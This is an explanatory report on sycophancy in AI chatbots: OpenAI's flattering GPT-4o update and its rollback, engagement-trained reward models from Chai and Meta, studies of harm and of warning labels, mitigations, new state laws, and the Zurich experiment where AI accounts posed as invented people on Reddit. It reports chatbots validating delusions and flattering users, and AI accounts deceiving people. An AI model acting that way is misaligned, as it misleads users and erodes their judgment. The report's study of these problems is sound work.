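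Withholding the instructions would also make the research harder to check. The size of the effect in Cheng's live chat depends on what the researchers told the disapproving chatbot to do, and readers know this only because the team published the instructions. The rule against suggesting actions also matters, because a chatbot that never mentions apologising may affect users' willingness to apologise, whether or not it flatters them. A reader who couldn't see the rule would have no reason to consider this.

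Surprising findings are the hardest to judge, because they are often the ones defenders most need. Knowing that users overlook selective evidence, for example, would help regulators as well as companies. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers can make a release more useful for defence by putting extra work into protective tools and publishing those too. Here, a team could publish the finding with a test for selective evidence. A team releasing test questions could publish the scoring method and a sample but keep the rest private, so that developers can't train their models on them.

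Hackenburg and colleagues released summary data and analysis code from their political experiments but withheld the raw conversations to protect participants' privacy. Anyone who wanted to copy their reward model would need conversations like these, so withholding them also makes misuse harder. But Cheng's live chat involved only 800 people, probably too few to train a comparable model, so privacy is the main reason to withhold those conversations.

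Withholding a trained model works only if the model is hard to rebuild. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version of GPT-2 to show that OpenAI's caution was pointless, and the warmth-trained models would be even easier to reproduce. A reward model trained on people's reactions is harder to rebuild because it requires tens of thousands of conversations with real people, which a misuser can't get from the paper. The same method could presumably predict trust or willingness to return instead of changes in political opinion, if a team had collected the right ratings.

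Such a model has defensive uses too. A company could use it to flag replies that seem likely to have an unusually strong influence on users, and researchers could study what it rewards. But neither use requires a public download. Large companies can train similar models on their own users' conversations, and a team could share its model privately with other researchers, as Grover's developers did at first.

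Any of these grades can go out of date. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to judge a paper as part of a line of work, because a later paper may supply what a misuser still lacks. Some people dismissed the danger from GPT-2 because its text was hard to direct towards a chosen subject, but other researchers soon began to solve that problem. A sycophancy finding that is hard to apply today could become much easier to apply if someone released a reward model trained on users' trust. That would mainly help small operators that have a chatbot but too few users to train their own reward model.

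## Whether companies already know what the studies reveal

A company with millions of users may gain little from published research on flattery, because it can already see how changes to its model affect return visits and thumbs-up ratings.

The best-documented case, OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, only partly supports the argument that companies already know what the studies reveal. OpenAI could see that users liked the new model, but it wasn't measuring how the model affected them.

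### How a sycophantic model passed its tests

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to the several others that score the model's answers during training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

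As a made-up example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.76 to 0.63. If that weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64, even though the scores from each signal are the same.

OpenAI then ran its usual checks. The automated test results were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test liked it. Some of the expert testers, who chat with each new model before release, thought it felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval, and released the model.

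Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Four of them said that users of HH, the version that won the A/B test, were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. By then the rate of daily and weekly return had become an important measure of success inside the company.

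The two accounts differ on what the testers knew. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. If the employees are right, people at OpenAI had identified the problem before the release but had no measurement of it to weigh against the A/B results.

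OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses, and one got it to say that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began rolling back the update, which took about a day.

OpenAI rolled back to the late-March version, called GG, which it described as more balanced. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback removed the version that people were laughing at, but left hundreds of millions of them with a milder form of the same problem.

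In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight when it used their feedback. The longer account a few days later went further. OpenAI said it would:

- add sycophancy tests to its release process
- treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early
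- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

### What the A/B test could and couldn't tell OpenAI

Before Cheng's preprint appeared, OpenAI had learned that HH brought people back. Its evidence was also more realistic, because it could observe whether people returned, while Cheng and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to use a chatbot again. OpenAI therefore had little to learn from the study on this point.

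The A/B test did not show why HH won, though, because HH differed from the older model in several ways at once. OpenAI traced the flattery to its use of feedback only after the public complaints. A controlled experiment that changes one behaviour at a time can isolate the cause, so a large company may still learn something about engagement from published research. The advantage is probably small, because the company can run the same kind of experiment itself.

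OpenAI knew much less about harm. Its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. An A/B test would not have filled this gap. The return rate counts a user as a success whether they come back every day because the chatbot confirms a delusion or because it is good at tax questions.

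The episode also suggests that publishing the research isn't enough to protect users. Researchers had described the risk of sycophantic models by 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI had access to the idea but still had no test in place three years later. Within days of being publicly embarrassed, it promised to add one.

### What companies publish about keeping users

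Several companies have published papers on their methods for making chatbots more engaging, and these are more useful to a manipulative developer than most academic studies of sycophancy.

The earliest study is from Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained small reward models on users' behaviour, without human raters. As in Hackenburg's later experiments, a reward model chose which reply to send, in this case from four candidates. The team followed new users for 30 days, comparing three reward models, each trained to predict something different, with the same chatbot using none.

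| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The replies that prolonged conversations most were different from those that did most to bring people back. Nobody could have found this in a single session with paid participants, so the commercial evidence on retention is better than the academic evidence, as well as more plentiful.

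Chai also announced that it was releasing the models, the code and an anonymised dataset of 50 million partial conversations, labelled by whether users continued, asked for another reply or gave a star rating. A cautious academic team would have most reason to withhold this kind of material. The labels measure engagement rather than flattery, and the chatbot was primitive by today's standards, but a competitor with no users could have started from this release.

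A later Chai paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), says that retention may not match the metrics of "true interest" and proposes using the time each visitor spends on the app instead.

Meta has gone further and published something close to an influence study on its own users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, first looked for a reaction that predicted whether people would still be using Meta's assistant in their second week. Heart emojis were the best predictor. If the share of hearts in a user's first-day reactions was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The team then trained a model to predict hearts and used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight given to the heart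 reward.

The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version with none. Its tone became "more positive and bubbly", and the increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and its safety score also fell. A version with less weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them and scored 4% lower on helpfulness.

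The method also had a flaw that would matter to a company, because a developer who simply maximised users' affection could end up with a chatbot that kept trying to end the conversation. People often send a heart as they leave, so the model learned to say goodbye. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some chats the assistant said it at every turn.

A second Meta team, which built characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, found a related problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that thumbs-up data would reproduce ChatGPT's sycophancy, because users tend to press the button at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. The team therefore used this data only to help select training examples and based its main reward on trained annotators' judgments of which replies were more engaging. Seven of the eight versions released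 after launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them.

Meta's engineers knew about sycophancy and took steps to avoid one cause of it. But the response measures they list cover things such as emojis, preachiness and needless refusals, not sycophancy or users' wellbeing. They count a rise in positive sentiment, from about 45% to 60% of replies, as an improvement. It may be one, but a more flattering chatbot would produce the same rise. They offer the paper as "practical guidance for teams building engagement-focused AI".

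If an academic withheld a finding about flattery and retention, readers could still get a tested method for retaining users from Chai or Meta. Some academic findings may still be harmful, but most add less risk because companies already provide such methods.

### What companies find when they look for harm

Companies have sometimes studied whether their products harm users, and learned things their engagement figures could not have shown. In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use it daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused those outcomes, since lonely people may chat more. But it gave OpenAI a reason to distrust heavy use as a sign of success. The results went online in March 2025, a month before OpenAI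 released its HH update to ChatGPT.

The researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the suggestion was not taken up until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the paper on this work, calls for more ways to measure emotional reliance while companies develop and run their models.

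OpenAI released GPT-5, a less validating model, in August 2025 and then analysed a sample of conversations. About 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, those percentages come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

Anthropic's researchers published the most detailed search in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). They used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for those that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgments that were not their own, or take actions they might regret. The most common severe cases involved false beliefs and occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The usual mechanism was sycophantic validation. In some chats, Claude answered stories of persecution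 with words like "CONFIRMED".

Users gave a thumbs-up to moderately or severely risky conversations more often than to ordinary ones, so a company that looked only at approval would have counted the risky ones as successes. Anthropic's preference model, which it had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, also sometimes scored the riskier reply higher in tests on artificial prompts.

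This is strong evidence that approval is a poor guide to harm, but the method has limits. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because they saw only one conversation at a time and could detect regret only if the user mentioned it there. Some users had sent messages Claude drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who had acted on a false belief still held it. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show what the same people would have believed or done after talking to a less agreeable model. Influence studies are designed to answer that question, and the answer is the main thing even a company with excellent data can learn from them.

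A company that knows about the harm may still give way to commercial pressure. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o, which had helped drive the company's growth, in August 2025, but restored it for paying subscribers when users protested. It retired the model in February 2026, when about 100,000 people were still using it every day, by Fortune's (2026) estimate. OpenAI's official reason was declining traffic, but The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials had said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm.

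Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from employees who spoke to reporters. Lawsuits may eventually produce better evidence. Internal Meta documents have become public in a case brought by New Mexico, and Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026) reports that they include warnings from safety staff. But those warnings concern sexual conversations with minors, so they don't show whether Meta knew how flattery affects adults.

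### Who lacks the data

Large companies can run A/B tests because they have so many users. A common rule of thumb gives the number needed in each group:

*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *δ*²

Here *p* is the share of users who normally come back and *δ* is the change the company wants to detect. Suppose 10% of new users are still active after a month. A company needs about 14,400 new users in each group to detect a rise to 11%, but only 1,600 to detect a rise to 13%. Rare reactions require far more data. Even with at least a million prompts for each version, Meta could barely distinguish its smaller gain in hearts from chance.

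Small companion-app makers can't detect most of the improvements that a large company finds routinely, but they have a strong motive to look for them. De Freitas and colleagues point out that the revenue of most such apps depends directly on engagement. These small companies seem more likely than any other potential misuser to gain from published results.

Small companies, however, know more than their size suggests. Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash, tests up to three new sets of instructions at a time on real users and judges them mainly by how many people return the next day, according to *SAGE* (2026). *Echo-N1* (2025) describes a companion model trained on both the developer's own data and public datasets. Other apps use tricks that don't come from research on flattery. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) found that Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app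 currency for opening the app each day, and that some apps express worry when a user has been away.

A small developer is most likely to lack a way of studying harm. Slingshot AI rejects new instructions that do worse on a sycophancy test, and a firm without researchers could do the same with a published test. Slingshot also defends targeting retention, arguing that people who used Ash more saw greater improvement in their depression scores. OpenAI and MIT found the opposite pattern among ChatGPT's heaviest users. Neither result proves cause and effect, but a developer that had read only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion about its own product.

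Small firms can no longer claim to be unaware of the general problem either, because the Attorneys General also addressed their letter about sycophantic outputs to Chai and Nomi. Another paper showing that people like agreement would add little to these firms' awareness or temptation. Narrower findings, such as which kinds of flattery users don't notice, could still help an unscrupulous firm because neither Chai's method nor a simple retention test would reveal them.

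**Political operators** have less data than app makers. They usually have no chatbot with regular users, and because the ballot is secret, they can't check whether a conversation changed someone's vote. But they can pay people to take part in an experiment. By the same rule of thumb, detecting an effect of *d* = 0.2 takes about 400 people per group, which a well-funded campaign could manage. Published experiments would save it that work, but the useful ones are Hackenburg's on persuasion rather than those on flattery.

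Fraudsters can't run a proper A/B test on thousands of users, but they get unusually clear feedback because the victim either pays or doesn't. A fraudster who tries a flattering script on 50 people learns something about whether it gets people to pay, while Cheng's results concern apologies and trust after a chat about a quarrel. Publication would help fraudsters least, unless researchers began measuring whether flattery makes people more willing to pay.

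## Whether knowing the effects leads to defences that work

A company or regulator that knows flattery harms users can protect them only if a remedy exists. Researchers have tried warning users about sycophancy and changing the models that produce it. Warnings have so far done little against flattery. Changes to the models can greatly reduce it, at least in tests, but they sometimes make a model stick to answers it should change.

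### Warning users about flattery

The easiest remedy is a label, which *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* tested in June 2026. Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng, who jointly led the study, had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel for eight turns with an approving version of GPT-4o. Only the banner above the chat differed between groups. One group saw no banner. A second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third read that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth read the same warning plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

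The notice that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The table shows how the two stronger labels changed people's answers compared with no banner, in *d*, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Sycophancy warning | Warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
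| Belief that it was objective | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in being right | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
| Willingness to repair | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

The researchers conclude that labels change how people see the chatbot but not how much it influences them, and so may give "a false sense of protection".

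The contrast is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The labels changed belief in the chatbot's objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief in being right by 0.08 or 0.09, which is almost as much, but only the first effect was statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance that the smallest worthwhile improvement was 0.15, and that they would call a label ineffective only if its confidence interval excluded an improvement that large. By that rule, the longer label failed to make people more willing to repair the quarrel, but the experiment did not settle whether either label made people less sure they were right.

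The labels did little, even on the most favourable reading. If we assume that people's ratings typically vary by about 1.7 points on the seven-point scale, the best estimate is that the longer warning lowered people's belief that they were right by about 0.15 points, and the largest drop within the interval is about a third of a point. In Cheng's earlier live chat, the approving and disapproving chatbots produced ratings more than a full point apart.

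Ibrahim and Cheng's team offers three explanations:

- A warning appeals to deliberate judgment, while flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for. Neither warning reduced that feeling. The paper also cites a 2010 study by Chan and Sengupta as evidence that flattery can influence people who recognise it as insincere.
- People may accept that chatbots flatter others but doubt that it is happening to them.
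- A label may make people think they understand how the system works, and so rely on it more.

The third explanation fits the results least well, because people who saw the stronger warnings trusted the chatbot less and were less inclined to use it again.

The warnings may also have led users to discount the chatbot's approval but not its arguments. Suppose a user reads the label and decides that the chatbot would approve 95% of the time if the user were right and 90% of the time if the user were wrong. By Bayes' rule, its approval should multiply the user's estimated odds of being right by only 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. But the chatbot also gives reasons, over eight turns, why the user's behaviour made sense. To discount those as well, the user would have to think of what it left out, such as how the other person felt. This would fit the earlier evidence that one-sided facts change attitudes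 more than validation does. A banner that prompted users to consider the other person's side might therefore work better than one that warned them about flattery.

Labels seem to work no better in politics. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* reports that Marvel and Ju (2026), in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, found that labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes in political discussions.

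### A warning that did work

Warnings can protect people from a chatbot that argues against their views. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short text telling people that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present only one side of an issue. In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each person's starting view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle of the scale.

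The warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%, or about two points on a 100-point scale. Some people in the second experiment also learned which way the chatbot would argue, but this added no detectable protection. People who saw a warning trusted generative AI about as much afterwards as people who did not.

This is roughly the reverse of what happened with the sycophancy labels, which lowered trust without reliably reducing influence. The difference may be that a warning about a chatbot that argues against your opinion gives you a reason to keep it, while heeding a warning about one that agrees with you means doubting yourself, which is less appealing.

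The wording may also matter, because Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned selective information and the sycophancy labels did not. The two teams also measured slightly different kinds of trust. One asked about the chatbot in the conversation, and the other asked about generative AI in general. Giving both warnings to users of both kinds of chatbot would show which difference matters. For now, warnings look more promising against propagandists trying to change people's minds than against companion apps that agree with everything users say.

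### Changing how models respond

A developer can also try to remove a model's sycophancy, most simply by telling the model not to be sycophantic. *SWAY* found that this produced only moderate reductions across six models and sometimes backfired. The paper measures sycophancy by comparing how far a model agrees with a claim when the user leans towards it and when the user leans against it. A model that judged only the claim would agree to the same extent both times.

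A more specific instruction worked much better. *SWAY* told models to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and sycophancy fell to near zero while the models still responded to genuine evidence. If a user asked about a quarrel, for example, the model would consider what it would say if the user had begun with "I think I was wrong" instead of "I think I was right".

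The user's wording also affects how sycophantic a model is. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested in controlled experiments how a message's framing provokes sycophancy, and based a mitigation on the results. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that models became more sycophantic as users sounded more certain, and that "I believe" provoked more sycophancy than "the user believes". Models were also more sycophantic about hobbies and social relationships than about medical or mental health topics. The people who most need another view may therefore be the least likely to get one, because someone who is sure they were right in a quarrel gives the model several cues to agree.

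Retraining can make a model less sycophantic without relying on instructions in each conversation. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, split the training reward into five parts, so that a model earned separate credit for:

- resisting pressure
- staying faithful to the information supplied
- keeping a consistent position
- not agreeing for the sake of it
- being factually correct

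The method reduced sycophancy in all five trained models. On one public test, it cut sycophancy by up to 17 percentage points, even though the test used a kind of pressure that was not part of the training.

Resistance to pressure can turn into resistance to being corrected. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured the two separately. In one of their examples, a model wrongly names Tchaikovsky as the composer of a violin concerto, then reads a note saying that Max Bruch wrote it. It should change its answer. If it had been right and the user had merely asked "are you sure?", it should have stood firm. The paper uses two rates:

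yielding rate = correct answers abandoned under pressure ÷ answers that were correct at first

updating rate = wrong answers corrected after seeing evidence ÷ answers that were wrong at first

A good model rarely abandons correct answers under pressure (a low yielding rate) and usually corrects wrong ones when given evidence (a high updating rate). Before extra training, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, abandoned 70.5% of its correct answers on average across four sets of questions. Ma and colleagues then trained it on pairs of replies in which the preferred one kept the correct answer. On a fact-checking set, this lowered its yielding rate by 32.9 percentage points, but it also lowered its updating rate by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note.

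This side effect does not always occur. On questions about obscure people and works, the same kind of training lowered Llama's yielding rate by 41.9 points and raised its updating rate by 9.6. Training on both goals at once also helped, but it failed to improve both in seven of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Training against pressure alone made Qwen3 8B, which had resisted pressure best to begin with, yield more on all four sets.

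Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which may explain why a crude attempt to suppress one damages the other. But their models were small, and the two may be easier to separate in larger ones. *SWAY*'s results suggest that asking a model to reason differently may also cause less damage than retraining it to stick to its answers.

These tests mostly used questions with a known answer. In a family quarrel, the equivalent fault would be insisting that the user should apologise for missing their sister's party, even after the user explains that she had asked them not to come. Users might put up with this even less than with flattery, since they already place less trust in chatbots that challenge them.

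### Where in training to intervene

The best fix also depends on when a model becomes sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues propose one for training on human preferences. They look for the model closest to the one that ordinary preference training would produce, on the condition that it is no more sycophantic than before that training:

minimise KL(π ‖ π_trained), subject to sycophancy(π) ≤ sycophancy(π_before)

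Here π is the corrected model, π_trained is the model after ordinary preference training, and π_before is the model before that training. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. In the simplest case, each answer either agrees with a false belief or does not. Suppose training raised the share of answers that agree from 30% to 50%. The corrected model multiplies the probability of each of those answers by 0.6 and of every other answer by 1.4. This brings the share back to 30% and otherwise changes what the model learned as little as possible.

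The remaining 30% may be the larger problem. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested three open models at every major stage of training and found that sycophancy was usually well established before preference training began, having developed during the initial training on text and the later training on example conversations. Shapira's constraint would then stop preference training from making a model more sycophantic but leave most of its existing sycophancy in place. *Don't Blame The Preferences* concludes that developers should start earlier, with their choice of text and example conversations.

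All these results concern what models write. They don't show that people who use a corrected model become more willing to apologise, or that they keep using it. Ibrahim and Cheng's team suggests that chatbots could offer several perspectives on a quarrel or, before giving an opinion, ask questions that help people think it through. Both ideas sound sensible, but the team has not tested either. It could test them with the same quarrels and questionnaires it used for the labels.

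### Whether newer models flatter less

The leading companies' models have probably become less sycophantic in obvious ways since 2025, but the evidence varies by measure. Anthropic reports an improvement in Claude, and DelusionEval found fewer delusional replies from GPT-5.4 than from GPT-4o, although that is not quite the same as less flattery. However, Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear trend across companies.

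Users also disagree about whether ChatGPT has improved. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes Reddit users who think it flatters less, others who think it is as bad as ever, and some who suspect the flattery is only harder to spot. The site's journalist ran five informal tests. When the journalist suggested that social media had made people happier, ChatGPT replied, "I agree with part of that". When the journalist suggested in a fresh chat that social media had made people lonelier, it replied, "Broadly, yes". Both answers then added qualifications, so ChatGPT was leaning slightly towards the user rather than gushing as it did in 2025. One person's five tests can't establish a trend, but they show a kind of sycophancy that could go unnoticed if ChatGPT gave fewer compliments.

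Public complaints seem to have done more than research to prompt OpenAI's improvement, since the company promised to test for sycophancy only after the backlash over GPT-4o. Research probably played a larger part at Anthropic, which already had its own test. In both cases, the useful research measured what models write. Experiments on users came too late to explain the first improvements, because OpenAI released GPT-5 before Cheng's preprint appeared. Such experiments may help shape later improvements.

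### What the new laws require

Experiments on users have had a clearer effect on legislation. New York and California began by requiring notices that a chatbot is not human, then moved on to rules about how chatbots behave with minors.

| Law | Notices | Rule on flattery |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law, in effect since November 2025 | At the start and every three hours | None |
| California's SB 243, signed October 2025 | Where users might think the chatbot is human; for known minors, at least every three hours | None |
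| California's SB 1119, signed September 2026 | Periodic, for minors | Reasonable measures against excessive praise or flattery of minors |
| New York's S9051, signed October 2026 | None | No flattery or sycophancy with minors |

WSKG's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) quotes Alex Bores, a state assemblymember, arguing that a reminder notice interrupts the process of "developing feelings and emotional attachment" to AI. WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the law also makes companies refer users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to a crisis centre. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, has a similar rule on suicide and adds a reminder for minors to take a break, but it does not mention sycophancy.

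The notices in both laws closely resemble the banner that had no detectable effect in Ibrahim and Cheng's experiment, where people saw it throughout the chat instead of once every three hours. That is good evidence that such notices won't protect adults from flattery. It is weaker evidence on whether they serve their original purposes, because the experiment did not test whether a reminder weakens an attachment that has grown over months or whether a prompt to take a break shortens a long session.

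California's newer law is the clearest case of an influence study helping to shape a law on sycophancy. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for a July hearing, cites Cheng's study as a reason to act. It repeats the study's headline figure of 49% but applies it to deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour, whereas Cheng's team reported it for users' actions in general. It also quotes the finding that one conversation made people less willing to repair a conflict.

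The July draft would have made companies prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies to children. It defined these as replies that validated the user, with the aim or effect of increasing engagement, to an extent likely to impair the user's autonomy or decisions. The final law instead requires reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery disproportionate to the context", according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. It keeps periodic notices that the chatbot is an AI but, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), deletes SB 243's separate rules for known minors. Most of the new duties begin in July 2027.

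The final wording is easier to enforce, because a regulator can look for excessive praise in a transcript without showing that it impaired anyone's judgment. But it fits the evidence less well, because one-sided arguments seem to sway people more than compliments do. A company could comply by cutting compliments and still give a teenager only the reasons they were right.

Another part of the law may be more useful because it would make companies look for the harm that their engagement tests miss. Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot to children, a company must assess the risk of harm and document how it will reduce that risk.

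**New York's ban.** As introduced in January, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026) would have banned only replies that put flattery or sycophancy ahead of a child's safety. The final text, *S. 9051--B* (2026), drops that condition and bans any output that engages in flattery or sycophancy with a minor. It applies from January 1, 2027, and companies can face civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* cites the bill as an example of proposed warning labels, but the final text does not require one.

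The law targets the model's behaviour, which the experiments suggest is where regulators should focus, but it does not define flattery or sycophancy. According to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, said that several categories are broad or undefined. She asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

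This will be hard to settle, because human advisers also sometimes tell people their feelings are valid, and a sad 14-year-old may need to hear it. A company facing a penalty for each violation might train its model to withhold agreement even when a child is right, or might stop serving minors. New York's attorney general can issue regulations under the law and could use them to exempt warranted support.

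The New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* says the bill draws on current research about AI companions and young users. But the main experiments on sycophancy recruited adults, so they can't show whether flattery affects children differently from adults. Lawmakers may still be right to protect children first, though part of their evidence comes from studies of adults.

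### What a null result is worth

The label experiment is more useful to regulators than to manipulators. Regulators can learn from it that labels should not be their main protection against sycophancy, and that a notice stating only that a chatbot is an AI probably does nothing against it. Without this result, more states might have required such notices and considered the problem solved.

Most manipulators could do little with the knowledge that labels barely hinder them. A fraudster won't put a warning on a chatbot. A company that has to display one learns that it may make people slightly less willing to return but does little to change their judgment. The company might then lobby for labels as a cheaper alternative to rules about how its model behaves. This is probably the most realistic misuse of the finding, but publication makes it harder because legislators can read the same paper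 and see how little the labels achieve.

A larger experiment could settle whether the warnings make people slightly less sure they are right. Researchers would need about 2,000 people in each group (16 ÷ 0.09²), roughly three times as many as before, to have a good chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.09. But an effect that small would hardly change the case for labels, so the money would be better spent on testing corrected models with real users. Those tests could show regulators how much sycophancy a company has to remove before people's judgments improve.

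## What the studies do to the people in them

Studies that test a corrected model on real users usually give other users the uncorrected one for comparison. Sycophancy research might therefore harm its own participants before it harms anyone else. A fraudster may never use the published findings, but some participants have to be exposed to flattery to produce them. How serious this is depends mostly on what participants agree to and whether the effect wears off.

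### The Reddit experiment

Critics of this kind of research most often cite a study of persuasion, not sycophancy. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people ask others to argue them out of an opinion. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 "deltas", the symbol a poster awards to a reply that changed their view.

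According to Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, the system generated 16 possible replies to each post, had a language model rank them in a tournament, and posted the winner after a random delay. Of its three versions, a generic one worked from the post alone, and another used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. A personalised version also had the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which a separate model had guessed from the person's posting history. The instructions for that separate model, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

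The accounts also used invented identities. One posted as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released and found that 43% claimed a personal identity or experience.

The researchers' draft reported success rates of 18% for the personalised version and 17% for the generic one, compared with about 3% for human commenters. The first two rates must be based on only some of the comments, because 137 deltas from 1,783 comments is less than 8%. If the rates are right, profiling people, which was among the most invasive parts of the experiment, added only about one percentage point.

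The university's ethics committee had reviewed a plan for the experiment in April 2024. It called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. The researchers told participants nothing and broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. The forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*) say the researchers also switched from the "values based arguments" in their plan to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

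The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on March 17, 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university, which replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, that the risks were minimal, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. On April 26 the moderators told the forum. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced that Reddit had banned all the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands. Within days the researchers decided not to publish, and they later apologised.

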